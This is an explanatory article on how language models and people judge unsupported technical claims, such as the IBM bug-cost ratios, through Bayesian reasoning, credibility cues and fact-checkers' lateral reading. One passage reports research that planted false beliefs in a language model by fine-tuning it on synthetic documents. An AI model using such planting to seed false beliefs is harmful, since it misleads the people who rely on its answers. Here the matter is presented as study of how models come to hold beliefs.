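# Teaching language models to weigh the credibility of technical claims found on the web

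## What does it mean to weigh the credibility of a technical claim?

Weighing the credibility of a technical claim that comes without evidence means judging how much the mere fact that someone published it should change one's belief that it is true. Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting it, piece by piece, across a huge collection of documents, most of them web pages. They encounter many such claims in those documents, and assistants built on the models encounter more when they search the web before answering.

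In *How much do bugs cost to fix during each phase*, a page on a software security vendor's website, Saini (2017) wrote that a bug found during implementation costs six times as much to fix as one found during design, and that a bug found in testing could cost fifteen times as much. Saini credits the figures to the Systems Sciences Institute at IBM. The page is clearly written and gives exact numbers, but it doesn't link to a study, state how many projects were counted or explain how anyone measured cost. It also recommends security testing at every stage of development.

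Laurent Bossavit, who researches the evidence behind common claims in software engineering, tried to find the IBM study. In his note *Rubric*, he traces the figures to a textbook by Roger Pressman, which puts the cost of a fix at 1 unit in design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cites a set of course notes from 1981. The institute was a training programme for IBM employees, and Bossavit could find no research that it did. If project data ever existed, they date from 1981 at the latest and perhaps from as early as 1967. Hillel Wayne writes in his newsletter *Computer Things* that a web search on the cost of bugs still brings up many articles that repeat a hundredfold version of the claim and credit it to IBM.

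The claim on Saini's page is unsupported, meaning that it comes without evidence that would make it more likely to be true, but it could still be right. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort of fixing a problem later. But all 171 projects used one development method, which the employer of two of the paper's four authors had created and promoted. D. M. Berry, in a paper on the costs of AI coding, lists the IBM ratios beside about a dozen other estimates, which also rise with delay, by amounts ranging from about sevenfold to a thousandfold. Late fixes probably do cost more in some kinds of project, but nobody seems to have shown that the ratio is fifteen.

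### How a model meets the page

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model goes through the page in order and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. It does this by reducing a penalty, −log p(next piece | text so far). When the next piece is "15", giving "15" more probability shrinks the penalty by the same amount whether or not 15 is correct. *Facts in Stats* (2025) points out that a model in training never receives labelled facts, or any marker that separates factual content from wording.

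From a page claiming that late bugs cost fifteen times as much, a model could learn that the claim is true or that security vendors like to print it, since either would help it predict the text. A discerning model would learn only the fact about vendors, but the training penalty alone does not force that choice.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers, ratings from people or other models, and tasks with checkable results. Developers can use this stage to teach the model how to handle sources, but by then the page has already affected the model's parameters.

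In retrieval, a search tool fetches the page and adds it to the model's context before the model answers. The model's parameters don't change. The page comes with its address and date, often alongside competing pages, and the model can reason about the page or search for the missing IBM study.

How firmly a language model holds a false claim can depend on how it learned the claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Some versions of the model got the claim in a persuasive prompt. Others got it through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text. In this case, the set was 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Both methods produced what looked like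 belief, meaning that the models asserted the claim and acted on it across differently worded questions and tasks (the word implies nothing about an inner life). When asked to write code for a smart oven, the models used the false temperature. The researchers then instructed them to distrust what they had learned and answer from first principles, and in another test had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The models often abandoned the prompted beliefs but mostly kept the fine-tuned ones, except those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity that used the inverse cube of distance.

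The direction of this gap probably carries over to ordinary web text, but its size may not. Forty thousand documents that all agree give a model far more exposure to a claim than one vendor's page does, and a prompt written to persuade differs from a search result.

Models also combine pieces of text more easily when the text is in their context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that named invented celebrities and then described them. When given a description and asked for the name, the fine-tuned model got almost none right, but with the same sentences in its context the model got nearly all of them right. Adding a model's inferences from the sentences to the training data closed most of the gap, and Slocum and colleagues likewise found that variety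 among the training documents accounted for much of the effect. If corrections behave like names and descriptions, a model with both Saini's page and the 171-project study in its context can compare them, while a model that trained on each separately may never connect them.

The two routes therefore call for different kinds of learning. The model cannot check pages during pretraining, so a remedy has to change which pages enter the training data or how far their claims spread into the model's later output. With retrieval, the model has to learn to read closely, compare sources, and sometimes leave the page to find out what others say about its author, a practice fact-checkers call lateral reading.

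### What an assertion is worth

Probability theory has a rule for how far an assertion ought to move a belief. Call the claim H, and let A stand for the event that a particular source asserts it. Then

P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)]

This is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. The left side is the odds that the claim is true after hearing the source. The right side is the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the source would assert the claim if it were true divided by the probability that the source would assert it if it were false.

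Suppose a reader initially gives the fifteenfold figure a 10% chance of being about right, or odds of 1 to 9. A careful source would publish the figure with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 8. Seeing it there moves the odds to 8 to 9, or about 47%. A vendor's blog might publish the figure with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, because the figure helps sell testing tools either way. That ratio is only 1.25, so seeing the figure on the blog would raise the reader's belief from 10% to about 12%.

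The blog raises the reader's confidence in the claim only slightly. Dropping to 2% because the page is shoddy would also be a mistake, unless the missing evidence is itself a sign that the claim is false (for example, if a true figure of this kind would normally come with a link). A model that simply believes everything less has therefore not learned to weigh claims. Such blanket scepticism pushes every likelihood ratio towards 1, whereas discernment means preserving the difference between the careful source's 8 and the blog's 1.25.

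Copies are where the sum most easily goes wrong. Five blogs carry the figure, and the reader multiplies by 1.25 five times, for a combined ratio of about 3.05. Her belief climbs to 25%. Ten blogs would take it past one half. If the blogs all copied one another without checking, the correct figure is still 12%, however many there are. (Whether repetition sways models in this way is a matter for a later section.)

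*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, against Bayesian assumptions of this kind. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose, as it should, from 0.85 to 0.94 when it was given sound evidence. When the evidence contradicted the right answer, accuracy fell from 67% to 57%, but confidence fell only to 0.83. Evidence from a more reputable source also raised stated confidence, but did not always improve the answers.

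### Who is speaking, and what they are telling you

People estimate the likelihood ratio in more than one way. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed. Vigilance towards the source means judging whether the speaker is competent and benevolent, that is, whether she knows and means to share what she knows. Vigilance towards the content means judging whether the message fits what the listener already believes. In one of their examples, you believe Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Because medical training takes many years, you must give up either your trust in Lucy or your belief about Gil, and you give up whichever you hold less firmly. They add that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but compatible with trust itself, much as people walk calmly through a crowd while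 loosely monitoring where others are going.

Both kinds bear on Saini's page. On the source side, a vendor has something to sell and borrows the name "IBM", which anyone can type. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how AI agents respond to pressure from users, points out that anyone can vouch for a source without giving anything up, so a listener learns little from the endorsement if the speaker may have other aims. People do seem to take such interests into account. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites recent work in which a Bayesian model best described how people discount an adviser with incentives.

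The page's content has a flaw that a reader can catch without knowing any software engineering. Saini writes that experts speculate that the battery management system was one of the problems with Samsung's Note 7 phone, but a few lines later treats this speculation as fact, writing that "this bug fix" has cost Samsung nearly $17 billion. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) applies the distinction between source and content to language models, and a later section covers its results.

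Vigilance about the source and vigilance about the content also affect each other. Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional accounts of argument strength leave out who is making the argument, while a Bayesian account can include both content and source. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that people spontaneously trust a source less after it makes an unexpected claim, and give a claim less weight when they think its source is unreliable.

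The numbers above show that this is reasonable. Suppose the reader cannot tell whether a page is a careful one or a blog and gives each an even chance. A careful page would assert the 10% claim with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, and a blog with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41. Once the page has asserted the claim, the chance that the page is careful drops from 50% to about 29%, and belief in the claim rises to about 22%. Had the claim started at 90%, the chance that the page is careful would have risen to about 60%. The danger is that a reader whose starting beliefs are wrong will lose trust in the sources that could correct them, and the same goes for a model whose starting beliefs came from the web.

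### The novice and the experts

A claim's content is little help in judging its credibility to someone who knows nothing about the field. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably choose between two supposed experts who disagree. Their arguments consist largely of what he calls esoteric statements, which the novice has no way to verify. She also cannot judge how well those statements support the conclusion. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence she might use instead, all of them limited.

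- The way the experts argue. If one of them meets every objection and the other never does, that is some sign of greater knowledge. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those as well.
- Agreement from other experts, which counts only so far as they reached their views with some independence.
- Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and professional credentials. These amount to agreement with whoever awarded them, and it can take some knowledge of the field to see which credentials are relevant.
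- Interests and biases. These are often the easiest thing to find out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to see from outside.
- Track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all. Almost nobody today can check a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there can. A person who keeps getting such things right must know something. The trouble is that novices can only occasionally get hold of the record.

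His treatment of agreement supplies the proof behind the five copied blogs. Let X and Y be two people who both believe H. The likelihood ratio for the pair is

[P(X believes H | H) × P(Y believes H | X does, and H)] / [P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

If Y blindly follows X, the two terms for Y both equal 1 and cancel, leaving only the ratio for X. They also cancel if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. In Goldman's example, creationists could outnumber evolutionary scientists without their numbers giving a novice any reason to side with the creationists.

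In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady objects that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is sound when the follower is indiscriminate, but it is doubtful that real followers are, since people choose whom to follow and some choose well. For example, an editor who reprints only figures she has checked adds evidence even though she never measured anything.

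Goldman's picture fits the cost of bugs rather well, though. Menzies and colleagues traced nearly every citation for the effect back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work. Works that rest on the book have more than 14,500 citations between them. The researchers found only nine sources of evidence from real projects, and the underlying data for much of the literature are no longer available.

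### Why technical claims are harder, and when confidence counts

Listeners can often check everyday claims for themselves. Goldman notes that a small child mostly hears adults talk about things they can both see, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and so has good reason to think that people tend to know what they are talking about. Technical claims offer fewer chances to check. Some become exoteric in time, meaning that a layperson can check them, as when a repaired air conditioner runs or a predicted eclipse happens. But a developer can't check an average cost ratio for the whole software industry this way, because they see only a handful of projects, each of them once, and can't see what the same bug would have cost if someone had caught it in design.

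A lay reader is also less able to check a technical claim against her background beliefs. She has no beliefs about repair costs that a fifteenfold figure could contradict. If a technical claim does seem odd to her, that may only be because she doesn't know the field, where true results are often odd.

Whether a claim is true also depends on what its number refers to. Menzies and colleagues collected NASA data on certain non-critical defects that took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. They also collected reports from engineers at Toshiba and IBM, who gave ratios of 1 to 137 and 1 to 117 for large projects but no data that anyone could check. All of these figures could be accurate. "Fifteen times" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the kind of defect, the size of the project and whether cost means hours or money, and a sentence on a web page leaves out those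 details.

A language model is only partly like Goldman's novice. Its training covers more of most technical fields than any one person could read, so it can assess many statements that are esoteric to a layperson. It is in the novice's position when the answer depends on unpublished data.

Confidence is sometimes a useful shortcut for judging a claim, and the same likelihood ratio determines when. Suppose an engineer says she is certain in 60% of the cases where she is right and 10% of those where she is wrong. Her certainty has a likelihood ratio of 6 and deserves attention. Marketing copy that sounds certain 95% of the time whether or not the claim is true has a ratio of 1, so its tone is no evidence either way. The difference comes mostly from the consequences of being wrong. Sperber and colleagues observe that among people who deal with one another repeatedly, misinforming others damages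 a reputation and can do the speaker more harm than good in the long run. The engineer's colleagues will remember her errors. A company's reputation suffers only if readers find the error and trace it to the page, and with the IBM figures that took somebody willing to hunt down course notes from 1981.

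## Why do confident and technical-sounding claims persuade people?

Saini's page on the cost of bugs has no study behind its figures, but it has clear prose, exact ratios and IBM's name. Readers often take such features, which researchers call credibility cues, as signs that a source is reliable. They apply heuristics, or quick rules, such as "a big company will have checked its figures". A reader can use that rule to judge the page in a second, whereas Bossavit had to trace citations back to 1981.

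### Looks, names and interfaces

Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site’s Credibility?*, had 2,684 people visit two live websites on a similar topic, pick the more credible one and, if they wished, comment on each. The pairs came at random from 100 sites in ten categories, including finance, health and news. Coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and a comment could count under more than one. The look of the site came up in 46.1% of comments, the accuracy of its information in 14.3% and the identity of its operator in 8.8%. For example, a man from Virginia preferred a site in a soothing green, "sort of like money", to one in a jarring purple, though he conceded that his reason was superficial.

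Counting comments shows what people noticed, which may differ from what moved them. Two sites side by side invite remarks about colour, and a reader who trusts a familiar brand may not think to mention it. Fogg and colleagues treat noticing as half of the process. A feature affects a judgement only if the reader notices it and then interprets it as a good or bad sign, so an informative feature that nobody looks at does nothing. In an earlier poll of 1,500 American internet users, people had called things like a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, yet fewer than 1% of the comments mentioned one. Fifteen health and finance experts who assessed the sites in their own fields cared far less about looks and more about the quality of the information, probably because they were able to judge it. (Expertise is no guarantee, though, since site design has also misled professional historians.)

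Readers also use shortcuts based on what surrounds a claim. Metzger and Flanagin, who review the field in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (2015), identified six of these shortcuts with colleagues over a series of studies. Readers trust a page because they recognise its name (reputation), because other people or a respected institution recommend it (endorsement), or because other sites say the same thing (consistency). They also favour what they already believe, and they trust a page less if it looks or behaves unexpectedly or seems to be selling something.

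These rules give mixed results for the fifteenfold figure. Reputation, endorsement and consistency all favour believing it, while the rule about selling is the most likely to make a reader suspicious.

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) adds cues that come from the technology itself, regardless of who wrote the content. The letters stand for modality (text or video, for example), agency (who or what selected the content), interactivity and navigability. Sundar told Project Information Literacy in an interview that people may trust a video over a text because "seeing is believing", and that a label showing that a bot chose a news story may lead them to assume the choice was free of ideological bias. A visible count of shares could also trigger a bandwagon heuristic. The model is a way to classify cues and predict which heuristic each will trigger. Experiments are needed to measure how much each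 cue changes belief, and the most useful ones here concern technical text.

### Equations, brain scans and spare digits

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. To test this in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about criminal records and job applications. He added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, that announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

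On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average. The difference was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social science and 13.9 among those in fields such as education. Among graduates in mathematics, science and technology it was −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Eriksson also reports no effect among medical graduates, but their average difference was 3.0 points and there were only 16 of them, too few to tell whether the equation influenced them. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100.

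This effect is small compared with the variation between readers, whose individual scores had a standard deviation of 21 points. Eriksson also didn't test whether mathematical training protects people, and those who choose to study mathematics may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people who can't follow an equation may reasonably associate equations with careful work, and only readers who can follow it can count it against the paper.

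Irrelevant neuroscience seems to work in much the same way. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original study, in which Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of findings in psychology. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they struggle to take someone else's point of view. The bad one just restated the finding that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of both explanations included an irrelevant claim that brain scans had traced the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe. The 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when they included the neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations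 lower when they included it.

Later work mostly supports the finding that extra neuroscience raises people's ratings of an explanation, but suggests the effect is modest. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 people, found a mild effect among laypeople, which was stronger for how satisfying an explanation seemed than for how convincing it was. In an experiment with 430 people, Väth and colleagues again found that the extra neuroscience raised ratings mainly among the less expert. But when they tested one of the original items on 887 biology and biochemistry students over several years, the good explanation scored lower with the brain scans (0.28) than without them (0.83), on a scale from −2 to 2.

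It isn't clear how much of the appeal comes from the neuroscience itself. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found with 322 people that longer explanations were also more satisfying, although Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length could not explain the whole effect. Pictures of brains may add little. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (Farah and Hook) re-examined the two studies usually cited as evidence that brain images are persuasive and found little support in them. One of the two, the 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, had not tested images.

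A number can impress readers simply by being more precise. Jerez-Fernández and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes the first, in which 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and guessed how confident each answerer had been. They thought a person who wrote "2,611 miles" was surer than one who wrote "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 people guessed prices in a game modelled on a television show, with suggestions from an audience. Players preferred to take further advice from audience members who had given precise figures such as $63 than from those who had given round ones such as $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that these findings concern perceived confidence, not true expertise. Participants were also not asked directly whether the precise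 people seemed more competent, though choosing someone as an adviser comes close to that judgment.

According to *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, precision may work as a cue to expertise unless people think it unwarranted. Pressman's figure of 6.5 for a bug fixed just before testing may persuade partly for this reason, since "6.5" looks like a measurement and "several times" does not. A reader has to know something about software projects to see that nobody could have been precise to half a unit.

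### Confidence, before and after the errors come out

Precise numbers may persuade largely because they make the speaker seem sure. People who use the confidence heuristic assume that whoever sounds more certain probably knows more. According to Gaertig and Simmons's (2023) summary of the research, people tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones (those who are confident only when they are right), at least when they cannot easily learn who was accurate. Research on eyewitnesses seemed to conflict with this, because a mistake hurt a confident witness's credibility far more than a hesitant one's.

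Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, reconciled the two results by varying what people could find out. Participants estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, received advice and could then revise their estimates. The advisers were fictional. Some averaged about 95% confidence and others about 30%. Within each group, some were always right and others always wrong while the participants were learning about them.

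In the first experiment, 184 participants saw the true weight after each of the first five photographs. The confident adviser who was repeatedly wrong received the lowest credibility rating, 2.23, compared with 2.84 for an adviser who was equally wrong but unsure. Accurate advisers were rated slightly higher when they were confident (4.00) than when they were unsure (3.67).

In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants did not receive this feedback. On average, they moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to a confident adviser's, but only 60% of the way to an unsure one's. The adviser's accuracy made no difference. Another group could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to get feedback. At least once, 53% of those with an unsure adviser did so, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser.

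This last result seems to deserve the most attention, because it means that confidence makes people less likely to do the check that would expose a bad adviser. Reading the web is also much closer to the version without feedback, since a developer can rarely test a vendor's ratio on her own projects.

### Repetition

People also tend to believe a statement more if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, in each of three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in all three sessions, and the rest were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the new ones stayed about level.

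The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. Knowing the facts only partly protects them. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants already knew, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt Scots wear.

Fluency requires no reasoning about sources, and one website that repeats itself could produce it. A reader who counts five blogs that copied one another as five independent sources is at least reasoning about sources, and can correct the count once she learns of the copying.

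### When the shortcuts work

It is still reasonable for people to use these rules, because nobody can trace every figure to its origin and in many settings the cues do correlate with reliability. Welsh, Navarro and Begg, who study how people give estimates under uncertainty, found that more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision carried information beyond people's stated confidence.

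The best evidence for the confidence heuristic comes from *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), which reports three experiments in which deferring to the more confident person was a good policy. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One partner had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face and nothing if they disagreed. The partner with better evidence was more confident and won the other over in 61% of trials, while the partner with worse evidence prevailed in 32%. Students with the poor likeness picked the right face 60% of the time after talking to their better-informed partner, compared with 7% for people who worked alone with it in a pilot study. In the second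 experiment, which used the easier task of matching shapes by size, the better-informed partner prevailed in 86% of trials. The third found similar effects when pairs communicated by instant message.

Heuristics of this kind fail when the cue is easy to fake. Suppose that 80% of reliable technical sites look professional. If that look takes a designer several weeks, perhaps only 20% of unreliable sites will have it. The likelihood ratio, described in the previous section, is then 4, and a reader who starts with an even chance that a site is reliable should move to 80% on seeing the design. Now suppose that free templates let 75% of unreliable sites look professional. The ratio falls to about 1.07, and the reader should move only to about 52%, but she will still move to 80% if she keeps using the old ratio.

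A cue that is easy to fake can stay reliable if nobody gains by faking it. Pulford's students could easily have feigned certainty, but a successful bluff would usually have lost them 20p. Pulford and colleagues contrast this with a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years. They expect the customer to be unmoved because the dealer's interests obviously differ from the customer's. That difference is often harder to see on a web page. Faking confidence can also hurt the faker later, as it did for the advisers whose errors were discovered, but only if somebody checks.

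Most of the credibility cues on a technical web page take little effort to add. An equation takes a minute to paste and an extra digit takes a keystroke. The Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab, where Fogg did his research, published advice for site owners on gaining credibility, which included making the site look professional and easy to use. AI assistants now supply some of the same cues. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined about 369,000 answers from real conversations and found that 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The saved records may have lost some links that users saw. Language models learn first from human text full of these cues and then from the ratings of people who respond to them, so Pradhan and Goley suggest that the models may learn to reward the appearance of statistical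 rigour over its substance.

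## What do professional fact-checkers do differently?

Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar web page almost immediately and use other sources to find out who is behind it, so they rely much less than most readers on design, tone and citations, which a site's owner can easily fake.

The best-known evidence comes from a small observational study, *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), in which 45 people evaluated live websites and searched for information. Ten were fact-checkers at well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, ten were historians with doctorates and university posts, and 25 were first-year undergraduates at Stanford. The researchers expected all of them to do well, especially the historians, who are trained to question who wrote a document and why. Each person worked on a laptop for about 45 minutes while thinking aloud. They could click on anything,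 open new tabs or leave the site, and the researchers reminded them before every task to do whatever they normally would.

### Two organisations of paediatricians

In one task, participants had up to five minutes on each of two websites with articles about bullying. One site belongs to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other belongs to the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members and no journal. The College's article advises schools not to single out any group of pupils as at particular risk, although studies have found that gay pupils are bullied more than their classmates.

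The College's site looks like that of a neutral medical body, with an official-looking logo and a .org address, and the article has an abstract, references and a doctor's name. Wineburg and McGrew gave each description of an organisation two points if it was specific and correct, one if it was vague and none if it was wrong.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
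| Average score on the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds (two never left) | 100 seconds (nine never left) |
| Which site is more reliable? | All chose the Academy | Half equivocated | 60% chose the College |

One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing its name into Google. He learned about the split from Wikipedia, where he also found links to newspaper coverage. After 80 seconds he went back to the article and noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out", which he now recognised as a way of talking about gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

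Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references, mostly as a reason to trust it. The ten references included two Yahoo News blogs and an online dictionary. One student guessed from the .org address that a government agency might have subsidised the site.

### Hidden sponsors

Another task used an article on minimumwage.com that argued that raising American wages to Danish levels would mean higher food prices and fewer jobs. The site's "About" page names the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. Neither organisation's website discloses that both are the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact-checkers found the firm, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians found it in about six minutes, and 40% of the students found it in about seven.

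Leaving the page was not enough. One historian opened a new tab within about a minute, but she searched for "minimum wage.com" with a space and no quotation marks, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to the site.

The fact-checkers were sometimes slower than the students. When participants had to find out who had paid the legal fees of nine pupils suing California over teacher tenure, students took 1 minute 42 seconds on average to find the name, and fact-checkers took 2 minutes 8 seconds. Many students took the name from the first page that had it, even if a party to the dispute ran the page. Fact-checkers spent longer choosing among the search results and confirming the answer, and scored 3.6 out of 4, compared with 2.4 for historians and 2.3 for students.

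These differences are large, but Wineburg and McGrew accept that small samples like theirs exaggerate differences. In Stanford's account of the study, Wineburg calls it "the opposite of a random sample". Two of the ten historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. The fact-checkers were also 13 years younger than the historians on average and did most of their work on screens, so profession may not explain the whole gap.

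The scoring also matters because participants earned points on the wage task for finding out who ran the site, which is close to what fact-checkers do for a living. They did not have to work out whether higher wages would raise food prices.

### The steps, and why they work

Wineburg and McGrew call the method lateral reading because fact-checkers open new tabs across the top of the browser, while other readers move up and down one page. Lateral reading can be broken into five steps.

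1. Leave the page, usually within about half a minute and before reading it properly.
2. Find out who is behind it. This means searching for the organisation's name, in quotation marks, with a word such as "funding".
3. Choose among the search results before clicking. Fact-checkers read the addresses and the short extracts under each link, sometimes on the second and third pages of results. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint.
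4. Trace the important claim to its origin. One fact-checker read on SourceWatch, a site about lobbying groups, that a *New York Times* reporter had visited the Employment Policies Institute and seen no evidence that it had an office. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and checked that he had said so.
5. Return to the original page and read it with this knowledge. She was back a little over two minutes after she started.

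The likelihood ratio from the first section helps explain why this works better than close reading. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an unfamiliar institute is a front for a lobbying firm. Its "About" page describes a nonprofit research organisation. Nearly all real institutes and nearly all fronts would write that, so the ratio is about 1 and her estimate should stay at 20%. Now suppose she finds that a reporter has called it a front. If reporters do this for 60% of fronts and, by mistake, for 2% of real institutes, the ratio is 30. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 30 to 4, or about 88%. Finding no such report would be weaker evidence in the other direction, lowering the 20% only to about 9%.

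The reporter's account is strong evidence because the lobbying firm does not control it. If he had found researchers at their desks, he would have written something else. His account therefore meets Goldman's condition for a second opinion, which must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. An article that paraphrased the firm's "About" page would fail this condition, even in a respectable newspaper.

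Many college libraries instead teach students to use checklists, with items like a named author, contact details and a recent date. Wineburg and McGrew think checklists may leave students more vulnerable, since an organisation that wants to look trustworthy can supply every item.

Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, offers a shorter routine, which he developed for teaching students:

- **Stop.** Ask whether you know the source and its reputation before reading or sharing. Stop again if the checking has wandered away from what you wanted to know.
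- **Investigate the source.** Spend about a minute learning its expertise and its agenda.
- **Find better coverage.** If the claim matters more than the page, ignore the page and look for the best source on the claim, or scan several to see what experts think.
- **Trace claims, quotes and media to the original context.** If an article cites a paper about a medical treatment, check what the paper found.

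Caulfield does not treat a bad motive as proof that a claim is false. He writes that a viewer should know the dairy industry made a video about the benefits of milk, but that this doesn't mean the industry can't be trusted. His third move goes beyond most of what Wineburg and McGrew observed, because it involves searching for the claim as well as for the people making it.

### Can people learn it?

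Students can quite quickly learn to leave a page and check it elsewhere. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (*Lateral reading*, 2021) added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course and tested 87 students before and after. The number who left a website about climate change to look it up elsewhere rose from 3 to 67. Average scores on the whole test rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The study had no comparison group, so practice at the test could account for some of the gain, though probably not for a jump from 3 students to 67.

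Students had more trouble drawing the right conclusion from what they found. Of the 67 who looked elsewhere, 31 still judged the site credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. The number who compared its content with the scientific consensus fell from seven to six. *Measuring what matters* reports much the same problem in answers from a ninth-grade biology class. The share of answers with an attempt at lateral reading rose from 7% to 61%, but some pupils discovered that Exxon Mobil funded a climate website and took this as a sign that the site was credible.

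Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, did have a comparison group. They studied the Digital Polarization Initiative, a programme at eleven American colleges and universities that taught an earlier version of Caulfield's moves. Caulfield is one of the paper's authors. The results come from one of the eleven institutions, where four instructors each taught a civics course both with the programme (136 students in total) and without it (94 students).

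The students judged four items of online content, such as a photograph of flowers that radiation from the Fukushima nuclear plant had supposedly deformed. They could score up to 4 on each, and full marks required checking other sources and reaching the right verdict. The average rose from 1.21 to 2.22 among students in the programme, while the comparison group went from 1.22 to 1.15. After adjustment for instructor, homework and other factors, the odds of a higher score were 5.7 times as great with the programme (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 13.7). For full marks the odds ratio was 36, but the interval ran from 7 to 185 because hardly anyone in the comparison group got full marks. In the raw results, students in the programme earned full marks on an average of 1.07 of the four items, and the comparison group on 0.03.

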